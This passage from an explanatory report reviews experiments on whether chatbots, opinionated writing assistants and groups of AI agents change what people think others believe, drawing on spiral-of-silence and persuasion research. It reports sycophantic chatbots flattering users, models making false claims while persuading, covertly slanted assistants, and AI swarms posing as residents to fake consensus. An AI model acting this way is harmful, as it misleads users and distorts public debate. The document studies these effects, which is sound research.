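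Intuition is a poor substitute for data on this question. Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the chatbot's effect on choices, and 82% wrongly expected it to make people's choices more different. The survey didn't ask about the effect on people's guesses about others, but there is no reason to think the researchers would have predicted that more accurately.

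### Neighbouring measures

Some studies measure things that sound like second-order beliefs. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Afterwards, they agreed more strongly that it is acceptable for people to seek advice (up 0.17 points on average), care (up 0.45) or friendship (up 0.47) from chatbots, or to share intimate information with them (up 0.74).

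The researchers describe these as changes in norms, but the statements measure participants' own attitudes about what is acceptable. A second-order question would ask what share of adults find it acceptable. A change in someone's own attitude doesn't show how that estimate would change, because a person who has warmed to chatbots may assume that everyone else shares her new view, or may decide that she is now unusual.

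It is also unclear how much of the change the conversations caused, because everyone in the study talked to a chatbot and no comparison group took only the five days of surveys. The experiment did randomly vary whether the chatbot tailored its replies to the user. Tailoring did not strengthen the shift, and it weakened the shift for advice. People with a tailored chatbot ended up slightly less convinced that seeking advice from one is acceptable than people with an ordinary chatbot.

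Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, asked people to compare themselves with others, which is closer in one respect to asking what others believe. After a brief conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more inclined to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Their attitudes also became more extreme and more certain.

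A person's "better than average" rating can rise because she thinks more of herself or because she thinks less of other people, and we can't tell which from the rating alone. A higher rating also doesn't imply that she feels part of a majority, since someone who thinks she is cleverer than most people may expect most of them to disagree with her. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that one sycophantic conversation made people surer that they were in the right in a personal conflict, but someone can be sure of that and still expect her friends to take the other side.

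Rathje and colleagues also found that participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, which seems to conflict with the idea that users discount flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a user who sees no bias does not discount flattery, so sycophancy should weaken convergence and, if it is strong enough, make people's views diverge. The two sets of results may be compatible if people adjust for flattery out of habit without being able to report it, or if they discount it when choosing how to split $3 but not when the subject is politics or their own intelligence.

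### An experiment that would answer the question

A decisive experiment would use real political issues with good polling, including some where people are known to misjudge what others believe. It would randomize what the chatbot says about other people's views separately from what it says about the issue. Five versions of the chat would be enough.

| Version | What the chatbot does |
| --- | --- |
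| Unrelated | Helps the participant plan a weekend trip |
| Arguments | Argues for or against the policy, at random, and never mentions what others think |
| Agreement | Agrees with the participant, without adding arguments or mentioning others |
| Vague cue | Argues as above and adds that many people support the policy, or that many oppose it, at random |
| Poll | Argues as above and quotes one of two real polls with different results, at random |

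On a divided issue, many people support a policy and many oppose it, so researchers could vary the vague cue without lying to anyone. Polls on the same issue often get different results because their questions are worded differently, so the last version is possible too.

The version with arguments alone would measure projection. If arguments that shift people's own attitudes by 10 points also shift their estimates of the public by 3 points, the researchers know roughly how much movement to expect from persuasion in the other versions. Any further shift in the versions with a cue would be a response to the cue. The agreement version would test whether sycophancy alone makes supporters and opponents each think the public agrees with them. But people who hear an argument may expect it to persuade others too, so the researchers should ask how many other people participants think have heard it.

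The main outcome would be a paid estimate of the percentage of adults in the country who support the policy. Participants would make this estimate a few days before the chat, so that they are less likely to repeat their earlier number, and again right after it. They would also rate their own attitude both times, and half of them would answer about the public first. They should also report what they think the chatbot said about public opinion, because *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* found a noticeable gap between the position an AI took and the position participants thought it had taken. Asking the main question again a month later would show whether any change lasts.

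*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) includes a measure of speech that could be reused. In one of its experiments, participants wrote an imagined social media post before talking to an AI and another afterwards, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share each. They also rated the first post again after the chat. A stricter version would ask participants for permission to publish the post under their names, as Morales and Samahita did.

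The experiment would need a large sample. Suppose again that estimates have an SD of 25 points, and that accounting for a person's earlier answer reduces the unexplained SD to 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in the gap between supporters and opponents, about the size of Conlon and Schwardmann's effect, the researchers would need about 2,800 conversations for each version of the chatbot, or 14,000 in total. If each participant discussed four issues, each with a different version, about 4,000 people would be enough, allowing for dropouts. If the experiment found no change in the gap, it could still rule out changes of more than about 2 points.

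## What do experiments on AI persuasion show about perceived majorities?

Researchers have run AI persuasion experiments with far more than 14,000 conversations. But these experiments mostly measure people's own attitudes, so they provide only indirect evidence about what people think most others believe.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

One early experiment used a writing assistant instead of a chatbot. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It was based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the assistant praise social media for half of these people and criticise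 social media for the other half.

Participants who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the side it took. Convenience doesn't fully explain this, since they wrote 63% of their sentences without its help on average, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task tended to argue for its side. The assistant also shifted their own attitudes by about 0.2 SD in each direction, less than the 0.5 SD effect on the posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the assistant that favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers.

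If posts shift more than attitudes do, someone who judged the majority by what these participants wrote would overestimate support for the assistant's side, even though the assistant told nobody what most people think. Jakesch and colleagues point out that other people read what users write with a model's help. They recruited 500 judges to label the opinion in each sentence, but did not ask them to guess what the writers or the public believed.

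Jakesch and colleagues consider three explanations for the change in attitudes. The first is informational influence, since the suggestions may have raised arguments that participants hadn't thought of. But the posts favored the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas good arguments should have persuaded people gradually. The second is normative influence, which the researchers thought was probably limited because they had presented the assistant as a tool and found nothing in participants' comments to suggest that they felt obliged to comply. The third is that the assistant changed people's behavior, which then changed their opinions. For example, people who have just written a paragraph praising social media may infer that they like it.

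Their doubts about normative influence concern only pressure to please the assistant. The assistant could also have added to pressure from other people by changing what participants thought others believed. An autocomplete suggestion is a guess at how a sentence will continue, so a writer might take it as what people usually say. The survey could not detect such a change because it asked participants only for their own views on social media, its effects and its regulation.

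Later research supports the third explanation. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people, showing them replays of their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished working out their own ideas, then developed the point it raised. Topics from the suggestions tended to appear in the finished posts even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The interviewees felt fully in control throughout. This process doesn't depend on writers caring what other people think.

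The effect also appears on topics other than social media. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people on issues including the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised testing. On a 1-to-5 scale, people who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who didn't, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This held even when the comparison included people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions shown as static text did, so the information in the suggestions can't be the whole explanation.

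About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning them before or after the task made no difference.

The abstract and the press coverage describe changes in participants' own positions and mention no question about what others think. The persuasive press inference, one route to a perceived majority, requires people to notice a slant, and most of these participants noticed none. The assistant may therefore have changed their attitudes without changing their estimates of public opinion. Or they may have taken suggestions that seemed balanced as a fair picture of what people say about the death penalty. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require asking participants what they think other people believe.

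### Large experiments with persuasive chatbots

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In three studies with 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom (some took part more than once), 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

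Agreement rose by 8.3 points when the researchers told a model only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when they told it to focus on facts and evidence. Across instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

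The extra facts were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns and published their results in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that promoted Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers had told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That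 is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over two points toward him (Smithsonian magazine, *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*).

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where people moved about ten points toward a candidate they had not preferred. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* notes that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. The published accounts give results for preferences and voting plans, but not for whom participants expected to win, which was the question behind Noelle-Neumann's puzzle about the 1965 election.

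Participants in this experiment also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). If a chatbot campaigning for Harris says that many voters are switching to her, users can dismiss the claim as part of the campaign. They might find the same claim more believable in reply to an ordinary question.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) complicates the finding about facts. The study tested seven models with 19,145 people on two issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, chatbots raised support for the lower fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video.

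Chen and colleagues compared an instruction to use facts, in Hackenburg's wording, with a plain instruction to persuade. The table shows the share of participants each model won over in the first experiment, in percentage points, averaged across the two issues.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
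| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

The gains for the first three models are small enough to be chance, while the loss for GPT-4.1 is much larger. Over both experiments, Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction to use facts makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT considerably less so. GPT may already have been choosing good arguments and then obscured them with weaker ones when told to use facts, but the comparison can't show this.

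The evidence so far still fits informational influence better than normative influence. Hackenburg's participants changed their views more when a chatbot made more claims about the issue, as we would expect if they treated its statements as evidence. A wish for acceptance explains this poorly, because having more facts gives a chatbot no more power to accept or reject anyone. It also doesn't explain why the same instruction would make one model more persuasive and another less so. Informational influence could explain this, because models can differ in how well they select and present evidence. This reasoning is indirect, since it infers people's motives from which messages worked instead of measuring them.

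### When the chatbot says that others agree

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a "norms" instruction, one of their eight, which told the model to show that others agreed with the position, especially people similar or important to the participant. On average, it was 0.04 points more persuasive than the basic instruction, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.5. The next table compares its effect with those of the other instructions, in points on the 100-point scale relative to the basic instruction.

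| Instruction to the model | Effect, all studies | Effect, third study | Claims per conversation, third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Show that others agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
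| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views first | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

In the third study, models made 4.3 claims per conversation under the basic instruction and nearly eight more under the norms instruction. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims should have added more than two points of persuasion, but agreement was slightly lower than under the basic instruction. The debate instruction produced about as many claims as the norms instruction but left participants about two points more favourable.

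Many of the extra claims were presumably about who supported the policy, and participants may have found these less useful than claims about whether it works. They may also have doubted the claims or cared little about the people mentioned. The model may also have dropped its better arguments to make room for endorsements. The negative result in the third study is only weak evidence that appeals to others backfire, because it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) and the results of the earlier studies were slightly positive.

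The model persuaded people about as much when the norms instruction told it to rely on claims about others as when the basic instruction let it choose its own approach. This doesn't show that such claims have no effect, because conversations under both instructions persuaded people, and the model may have made some appeals to popularity under the basic instruction too.

Other evidence is limited. In *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R*, an exploratory study about COVID-19 rules and vaccines, the robot's appeal to popularity was counterproductive. However, only participants who initially disagreed with the robot heard its persuasive arguments, and there were very few of them.

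An appeal to experts tells users what a particular group believes, but not what the public believes. DiGiuseppe and Robison told ChatGPT to argue for "the consensus view held by academic economists", according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the journal version of their study. A user who learns that economists reject rent control may even conclude that most of the public disagrees with them, because she did herself before the conversation.

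The norms result concerns participants' own attitudes, so their perceptions of the majority could have changed a lot without the experiment detecting it. Suppose a participant thinks 40% of Britons support a policy, and the chatbot convinces her that the figure is 60%. If she cares only about whether the policy works, her own agreement doesn't change and the experiment records no effect. But she now believes most Britons support the policy, and she may feel differently about discussing it at work.

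This experiment could have measured perceived majorities with one more question at the end, asking what percentage of the public supports the policy. The answers under the norms instruction could then have been compared with those under the other instructions. The models held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, so an even split would have given the norms instruction over 11,000, while the experiment proposed earlier needs only about 2,800 per version. Hackenburg and colleagues did ask participants to explain in their own words why their attitudes had changed. Searching those answers for mentions of other people would at least show whether participants noticed the appeals.

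### When nobody asks for an argument

The chatbot experiments so far used models instructed to persuade. Shu, Karell and colleagues studied something closer to everyday use, a request for historical information (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). A sample of 1,912 people resembling the American population read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's accounts, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request.

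Participants then gave their own views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's summaries averaged 3.57. The summaries were factually accurate, so the difference came from framing and emphasis. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a liberal slant, readers of all political leanings expressed more liberal views. A conservative slant mainly affected people who were already conservative.

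Karell calls the effects modest and had thought the study might well find none. The team chose obscure events because people have few fixed opinions about them, so a summary of a famous event would probably have a smaller effect. Still, the default summaries show that a chatbot can shift users' attitudes when they want only information. The slant in such summaries could add to pluralistic ignorance if it also affected what readers think others believe. But the study measured only readers' own opinions, and a summary of a 1919 strike gives them little information about what Americans think of strikes now.

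In another experiment, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement, while others debated a standard chatbot or one given personal information about them. Participants' opinions barely shifted, while the chatbot's position moved more, toward the participant's. Both shifted more when the chatbot had personal information, and turns in which participants told personal stories were the most likely to change either side's position.

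This doesn't seriously conflict with the larger studies. If the three groups were equal, each had about 90 people, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations from final answers alone. The chatbot may also have weakened its case by retreating, whereas Hackenburg's models were given one position to defend and told to be persuasive.

The chatbot's retreat could affect perceived majorities in a way that attitude scores would miss. A participant who sees a chatbot move toward her view may think her argument would persuade people too, and expect her side to grow. In Noelle-Neumann's theory, that expectation matters more than the side's current size. Jiang and colleagues asked how close the chatbot's position was to the participant's at the start and at the end. Those questions would be a good basis for testing this if the researchers added one about how public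 opinion is likely to change.

### From a changed attitude to a changed estimate

We can use the false consensus effect to estimate roughly how far Anna's estimate of public support might move when a chatbot changes her attitude. Suppose that people who completely agree with a policy estimate public support to be 10 points higher than people who completely disagree, and that estimates rise evenly in between. This 10-point difference is about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on some climate policies. An 8.3-point increase in Anna's agreement, the effect of Hackenburg's basic instruction, would then raise her estimate by about 0.8 points.

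Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moves people who initially disagree by 26.1 points. On the same assumptions, even that shift would raise their estimates of public support by only 2.6 points, so few would go from thinking a policy is unpopular to thinking most people support it.

Even these figures may be too high. Supporters and opponents often have different friends and follow different news, which could explain part of the gap between their guesses. An opponent whom a chatbot converts still has the same friends, so her guess may not move by the full gap. She may also assume that most people haven't heard the facts that changed her mind, since they were new to her. But the figures would be too low if she expects chatbots to persuade many other people as well.

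Existing evidence doesn't settle which of these happens. In Conlon and Schwardmann's economic tasks, people's guesses about others moved roughly in step with their own choices. In Mutz and Soss's newspaper study, readers' guesses about others moved without any change in their own opinions. An experiment's effect on attitudes, whether large or absent, is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect on people's beliefs about what others think.

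Someone who changes her mind can come to see herself as in the minority even if her estimate of public opinion stays the same. Suppose Carla opposes the congestion charge and thinks 60% of residents agree with her. A chatbot persuades her to support it, without mentioning public opinion. She still thinks 60% of residents oppose it, so she now feels outnumbered. If the spiral of silence theory is right, she should become a little less willing to talk about the charge, even though she has new arguments for it.

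Private persuasion could also leave a city's residents wrong about what most of them believe. Suppose 46% of residents support the charge and the average guess is also 46%. Chatbots then persuade 8% of residents to switch from opposing the charge to supporting it, which raises support to 54%. If each convert raises her guess by 10 points and nobody else's changes, the average guess rises by only 0.8 points, to 46.8%. That is about 7 points too low and wrongly puts supporters in the minority, although no chatbot has said anything false about public opinion. The error would shrink as converts told other people that they had changed their minds.

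## Do several AI agents in one conversation look like a majority?

Several AI agents in one chat can form a majority, while a single chatbot can only make claims about one. An agent here is a language model that takes part in a conversation under its own name. If Anna says she supports her city's congestion charge and three agents reply that it is a bad idea, she is outnumbered in that conversation, even if most of the city's residents agree with her.

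Asch's experiments suggest that conformity depends on how many people disagree with someone. Participants in his line-judging task almost never gave in to a single opponent. They gave the wrong answer about 14% of the time when facing two opponents and about 32% of the time when facing three. Adding more opponents made little difference, but when one other person answered correctly, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. Dolan (2024) describes a study in which people in video meetings went along with the group's view of moral dilemmas, much as people do face to face.

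But Asch's groups consisted of people, and AI agents can't shun Anna for disagreeing. If the same model writes all their messages, three agents may be no more independent than one agent that replies three times.

### Three agents against one participant

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested whether people respond to agreement among AI agents. Each of the 127 British and American participants joined a group chat with three agents, all running on GPT-4o. They discussed a value question, such as a policy preference, and a factual claim. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the chat and at each of its four rounds.

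The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three arrangements. In the majority arrangement, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority arrangement, one agent opposed the participant and two agreed. The diffusion arrangement began like the minority one, but one of the supportive agents switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual claims, the unanimous majority changed opinions fastest and most. It moved them 0.68 to 1.06 SD further than diffusion did, depending on the round, which is a medium to large effect. Confidence also rose quickly with a unanimous majority, and by the middle of the conversation it had risen 0.67 to 0.80 SD more than with a lone dissenter (the minority arrangement). Under diffusion, confidence rose later, but by the end it had risen 0.77 SD more than in the minority arrangement. Lee and Lee conclude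 that people use agreement among agents as a quick sign that a claim is true. On value questions, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

This pattern fits informational influence better than normative influence. If participants had wanted the agents' approval, they should have moved toward the agents' position on policy preferences too. But the large effects on opinion are in absolute change, which counts a shift away from the agents' position the same as a shift toward it. When the researchers took direction into account, the overall difference between the majority and diffusion arrangements narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

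When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their view more firmly. Some dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously. Gradual agreement reassured some people, but others became suspicious when an agent switched sides without explanation.

The fuller account of the experiment, Lee and Lee's *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (2026), distinguishes compliance (going along with others) from conversion (a genuine change of belief). Neither is a second-order belief, since someone may decide that three agents are right about a fact without thinking that most people know it. The researchers measured opinions, confidence, the agents' credibility and how far participants felt they had complied or converted, but not what participants thought the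 public believed.

Three opposing agents are also likely to make more arguments than one, and more arguments tend to be more persuasive. NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* describes an experiment by Tianqi Song and colleagues that addressed this problem by keeping the content of the conversation the same however many agents delivered it. In the experiment, 94 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents that they knew were AI. Several agents still made participants feel more social pressure than one agent did, and shifted their opinions further.

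The difference between facts and values may not hold for every subject. Opinions about paintings are closer to taste than to factual claims, but in *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), participants who discussed two paintings with five agents changed their opinions significantly more than those who discussed them with one.

How much such a group should change a user's estimate of public opinion depends on whether the user should count its members separately. If Ben treated each of three favourable agents as two randomly chosen people who were in favour, his rough guess of 50% would rise to 69%. But if he realised that the same model was behind all three, he would have no reason to go above the 58% that one agent would justify.

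### AI coworkers in a group chat

Two experiments by Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University, published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in June 2026, measured what people say among AI agents. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026), an article on a French news site, 360 Americans imagined they had just started a new job and been invited to an informal group chat by three coworkers. One coworker raised a subject, gave an opinion and asked for the newcomer's. The subjects were guns, immigration, abortion, compulsory childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary schools.

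AI agents played the coworkers and consistently took either liberal or conservative positions. Participants knew from the start that their coworkers were AI. Another model, GPT-5.2, then rated the position the participant expressed in each conversation, from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative).

Participants in conservative chats averaged +0.21 and those in liberal chats −0.56, a gap of 0.77 points. In the second experiment, participants also placed their own ideology on a five-point scale before the chat. After the researchers adjusted for this, the averages were +0.12 and −0.38, a gap of 0.50. If both kinds of chat had equally large effects, each moved the average participant by about a quarter of a point on a scale four points wide. Participants' own ideology explained 22% of the differences in what they said, while whether the chat was conservative or liberal explained 4%.

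That 4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20, twice the average that Matthes and colleagues found between perceived support and willingness to speak. But the two figures describe different behaviour, because studies of the spiral of silence measure whether people speak, whereas Mitsui and Kawamura's participants had a coworker waiting for their answer. Dolan (2026), in *People shift their political opinions to match the room in small group chats*, points out that silence can attract attention in a small group whose members expect to meet again, while users of a large public platform can scroll past unnoticed. Someone who can't easily stay silent may soften her answer instead, and others in the chat would then misjudge what she thinks, much as they would if she had said nothing.

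The experiments don't show whether participants' private views changed too. They compared what participants wrote with an ideology they had reported beforehand, so a participant who sounded more conservative may have been polite, persuaded or both. To detect a lasting change, researchers would have to ask participants about the same five subjects before the chat and again afterwards, out of the coworkers' sight.

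The setting also makes it hard to say why people adapted. Participants had no job at stake and no real coworkers to face later. They may have followed habits they use with real colleagues. But the researchers had asked them to imagine being new at a company, so they may also have acted out what a sensible new employee would say. In that case, the result is better evidence of how people think one should behave at work than of the power of AI agents.

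Participants also did not have to work out what most people in the chat believed, because the coworkers told them. The experiment set the opinion climate in the chat and measured how participants responded to it. It does not show whether three conservative coworkers would also make someone think that the country is more conservative. People who know that the coworkers are programmed have good reason not to draw that conclusion.

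### How agents change a group's habits

In those chats, one human faced a group of AI agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (September 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues put humans and AI agents in the same group and watched it settle on a convention. In each of 40 rounds, they paired participants at random and asked both to describe the same tangram, an abstract shape made of geometric pieces. Each participant then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Participants didn't know who their partner was, or whether it was a person.

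The researchers varied the share of AI agents and measured how similar the group's descriptions had become by the last round.

| Share of agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further toward the other side's wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.70 | (no agents) |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents, but the difference was not significant |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | Humans |
| 50% | 0.59 | Humans |
| 75% | 0.73 | Humans |

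A few agents seemed to help people agree, while a larger minority disrupted agreement. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, agreement returned, but on the kind of description the agents favored. Groups with many agents listed parts, such as "triangle" and "square", while groups with few agents used descriptions based on familiar things, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". The comparison at the low end is shaky because the 12.5% condition included only three agents.

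The agents made up a third of the group but contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. Chen and colleagues say this was mainly because the agents ran on the same model, so their descriptions were similar from the start, and because the agents changed their wording less than people did in the early rounds.

Similarity among agents can make a minority view look like the norm. Suppose a group has eight people, who each begin with a different description, and four agents, which all begin with nearly the same one. Someone who meets several members will hear the agents' description more often than any other, so it will look like the emerging norm even though two-thirds of the group has never used it. The same could happen with opinions if people had many different reasons for disliking a policy and the agents all repeated one argument in its favour.

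People were reluctant at first to copy wording from partners they thought were AI, but they copied more of it as the agents' wording approached the group's norm. A weaker model had much less influence. When Chen and colleagues used a weaker model for a third of the group, agreement recovered from 0.53 to 0.73.

However, describing a tangram is different from stating a view on abortion. The game rewards people for matching their partners, nobody has a conviction to hide, and there is no correct description. The experiment shows how agents can change what is usual in a group, and so what its members see others do, but not that people would misjudge what others privately think.

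### When nobody knows which voices are AI

Anna can disregard three labelled agents when she judges opinion in her city, but if the same agents post as residents, it would be reasonable for her to count each as a resident. If a local discussion has ten comments for the charge and ten against, five agents posing as residents who dislike it would reduce the support seen by a reader who trusted the thread from 50% to 40%. Normative influence also becomes more plausible, because Anna may think the agents are neighbours who could hold her opinion against her.

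*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article by Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues published in *Science* in January 2026, warns about this on a much larger scale. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal, vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. The accounts can join separate communities and make the same view appear to arise independently in each, which the article calls synthetic consensus. People tend to give weight to a view that many apparently unconnected people share, so the false appearance of agreement could influence them even if the individual posts are unremarkable.

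Older bots were often easy to detect because they posted identical text. Some of Lee and Lee's participants resisted agents that sounded scripted, but accounts with distinct voices would lack that warning sign. Schroeder and colleagues propose tools to detect suspicious coordination, better ways to verify where content comes from, and an observatory to share evidence of influence campaigns. Their article is a forecast based on what the technology can do, and it does not measure how much a swarm has changed anyone's estimate of public opinion.

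An earlier computer model connects such accounts to the spiral of silence. In *Are social bots a real threat?* (2019), Ross, Pilz and colleagues simulated a social network in which everyone holds one of two opinions. The simulated people never change their opinion, but they gain confidence when their contacts voice agreement and lose it when their contacts disagree. They speak only when their confidence is above a personal threshold, while bots always voice the same opinion. In a highly polarised network, bots making up 2% to 4% of members could be enough to tip the opinion climate their way in about two out of three cases, depending on how densely connected the network was and where the bots sat in it.

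This result depends on the model's assumptions. An evenly divided network is the easiest kind to tip, because a few extra voices can change which side seems larger. The simulated people can't tell bots from humans, and they judge the climate of opinion only by their contacts in the network, whereas real people also have polls, newspapers and conversations at work. Ross and colleagues based their rules on empirical research, but the model can only show what would happen if people followed those rules, not whether they do.

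The weak average link between feeling outnumbered and falling silent makes the spiral especially hard to sustain. If only about one in ten people who come to feel outnumbered stop speaking, as the average correlation implies, each person who goes quiet would have to make at least ten others feel outnumbered to keep the spiral going. That could happen in a closely balanced group where everyone follows the same few speakers, but it is hard to imagine where one side already has a clear lead or where people barely notice who has stopped posting.

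### Why simulated silence is not evidence about people

Researchers have since replaced such simple rules with language models. Every participant in these simulations is an AI agent, and the agents often behave as theories of conformity predict. PsyPost describes a version of Asch's line task in which models that answered almost perfectly on their own often conformed when a group of other agents disagreed.

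Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, had 100 agents rate a film one after another on a scale from 1 to 10. When each agent had a distinct personality profile and also saw the average of the earlier ratings, a small early lead for one side tended to grow until the other side almost vanished. Ratings stuck near their starting point when agents saw only the average, and stayed diverse when agents had only profiles. But every agent had to give a rating, so none could stay silent. The minority view faded because later agents rated differently, whereas in Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence theory people keep an opinion but stop voicing it. Zhong and colleagues note that her psychological explanation doesn't directly apply to language models.

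*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) comes closer to pluralistic ignorance. The researcher simulated groups of 20 agents and instructed 16 in each group to privately oppose a policy. The instructions also told these 16 that they wanted to fit in and gave them reasons to believe they were in the minority. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64% and 94% of these opponents made neutral or supportive public statements.

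The agents' instructions supplied most of the features that make this pluralistic ignorance. Real fraternity members or Saudi husbands form a mistaken idea of the majority from what they see around them, but these agents were given one in their instructions. When YS removed both the description of the supposed majority and the wish to fit in, conformity fell only to between 52% and 92%, so the models have some tendency to conform without those prompts. However, the researcher still assigned the agents' private opinions, and a model that drops an assigned opinion may be doing something quite different from a person who hides a conviction.

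Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Before-Speak*, simulated a town hall meeting on a climate policy. Before anyone spoke, each agent filled in a private record that included its perception of the prevailing opinion, its perceived risk of isolation and its willingness to speak. Agents that recorded more pressure to stay silent were less willing to speak. This is weaker evidence for Noelle-Neumann's theory than the same result in people would be, because the researchers built the theory's concepts into the record, and a language model that has just written that speaking is risky will tend to write something consistent with that next. The model may also have learned the theory from its training text.

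The models also differ too much from one another to stand in for people. YS had one agent openly voice doubts about the policy and ask whether it was alone. Public opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with Kimi-K2.7. A researcher who used only one model might conclude that a lone dissenter often matters or never does, depending on the model. YS suggests that most of the models make social norms look more stable than they are in human societies. To find out which model comes closest, researchers would need to run the experiment with people, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

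These studies do provide evidence about the agents themselves, which matters when people read what groups of agents write. Developers might give several agents different viewpoints so that a user can watch them debate a policy. If the agents drift toward whichever side gains an early lead, the user will see disagreement turn into consensus, even if no agent has made a new argument.

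## Do chatbot conversations change what people are willing to say to others?

The spiral of silence is about what people say to each other, so a chatbot's effect on it depends on what users say to others afterwards. Suppose Anna discusses the congestion charge with a chatbot and then goes to lunch with her colleagues. She may find it easier to speak because she has rehearsed her arguments, or she may say less because she no longer feels the need to talk about the charge. She may also feel more confident if the chatbot agreed with her, or keep quiet if it argued against her and she expects her colleagues to do the same.

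Most of these reasons don't depend on her estimate of public support. An experiment on what people are willing to say therefore tests the spiral of silence only if it also measures what participants think others believe and checks whether that belief explains what they say. No chatbot experiment seems to have done this.

### Rehearsal or replacement?

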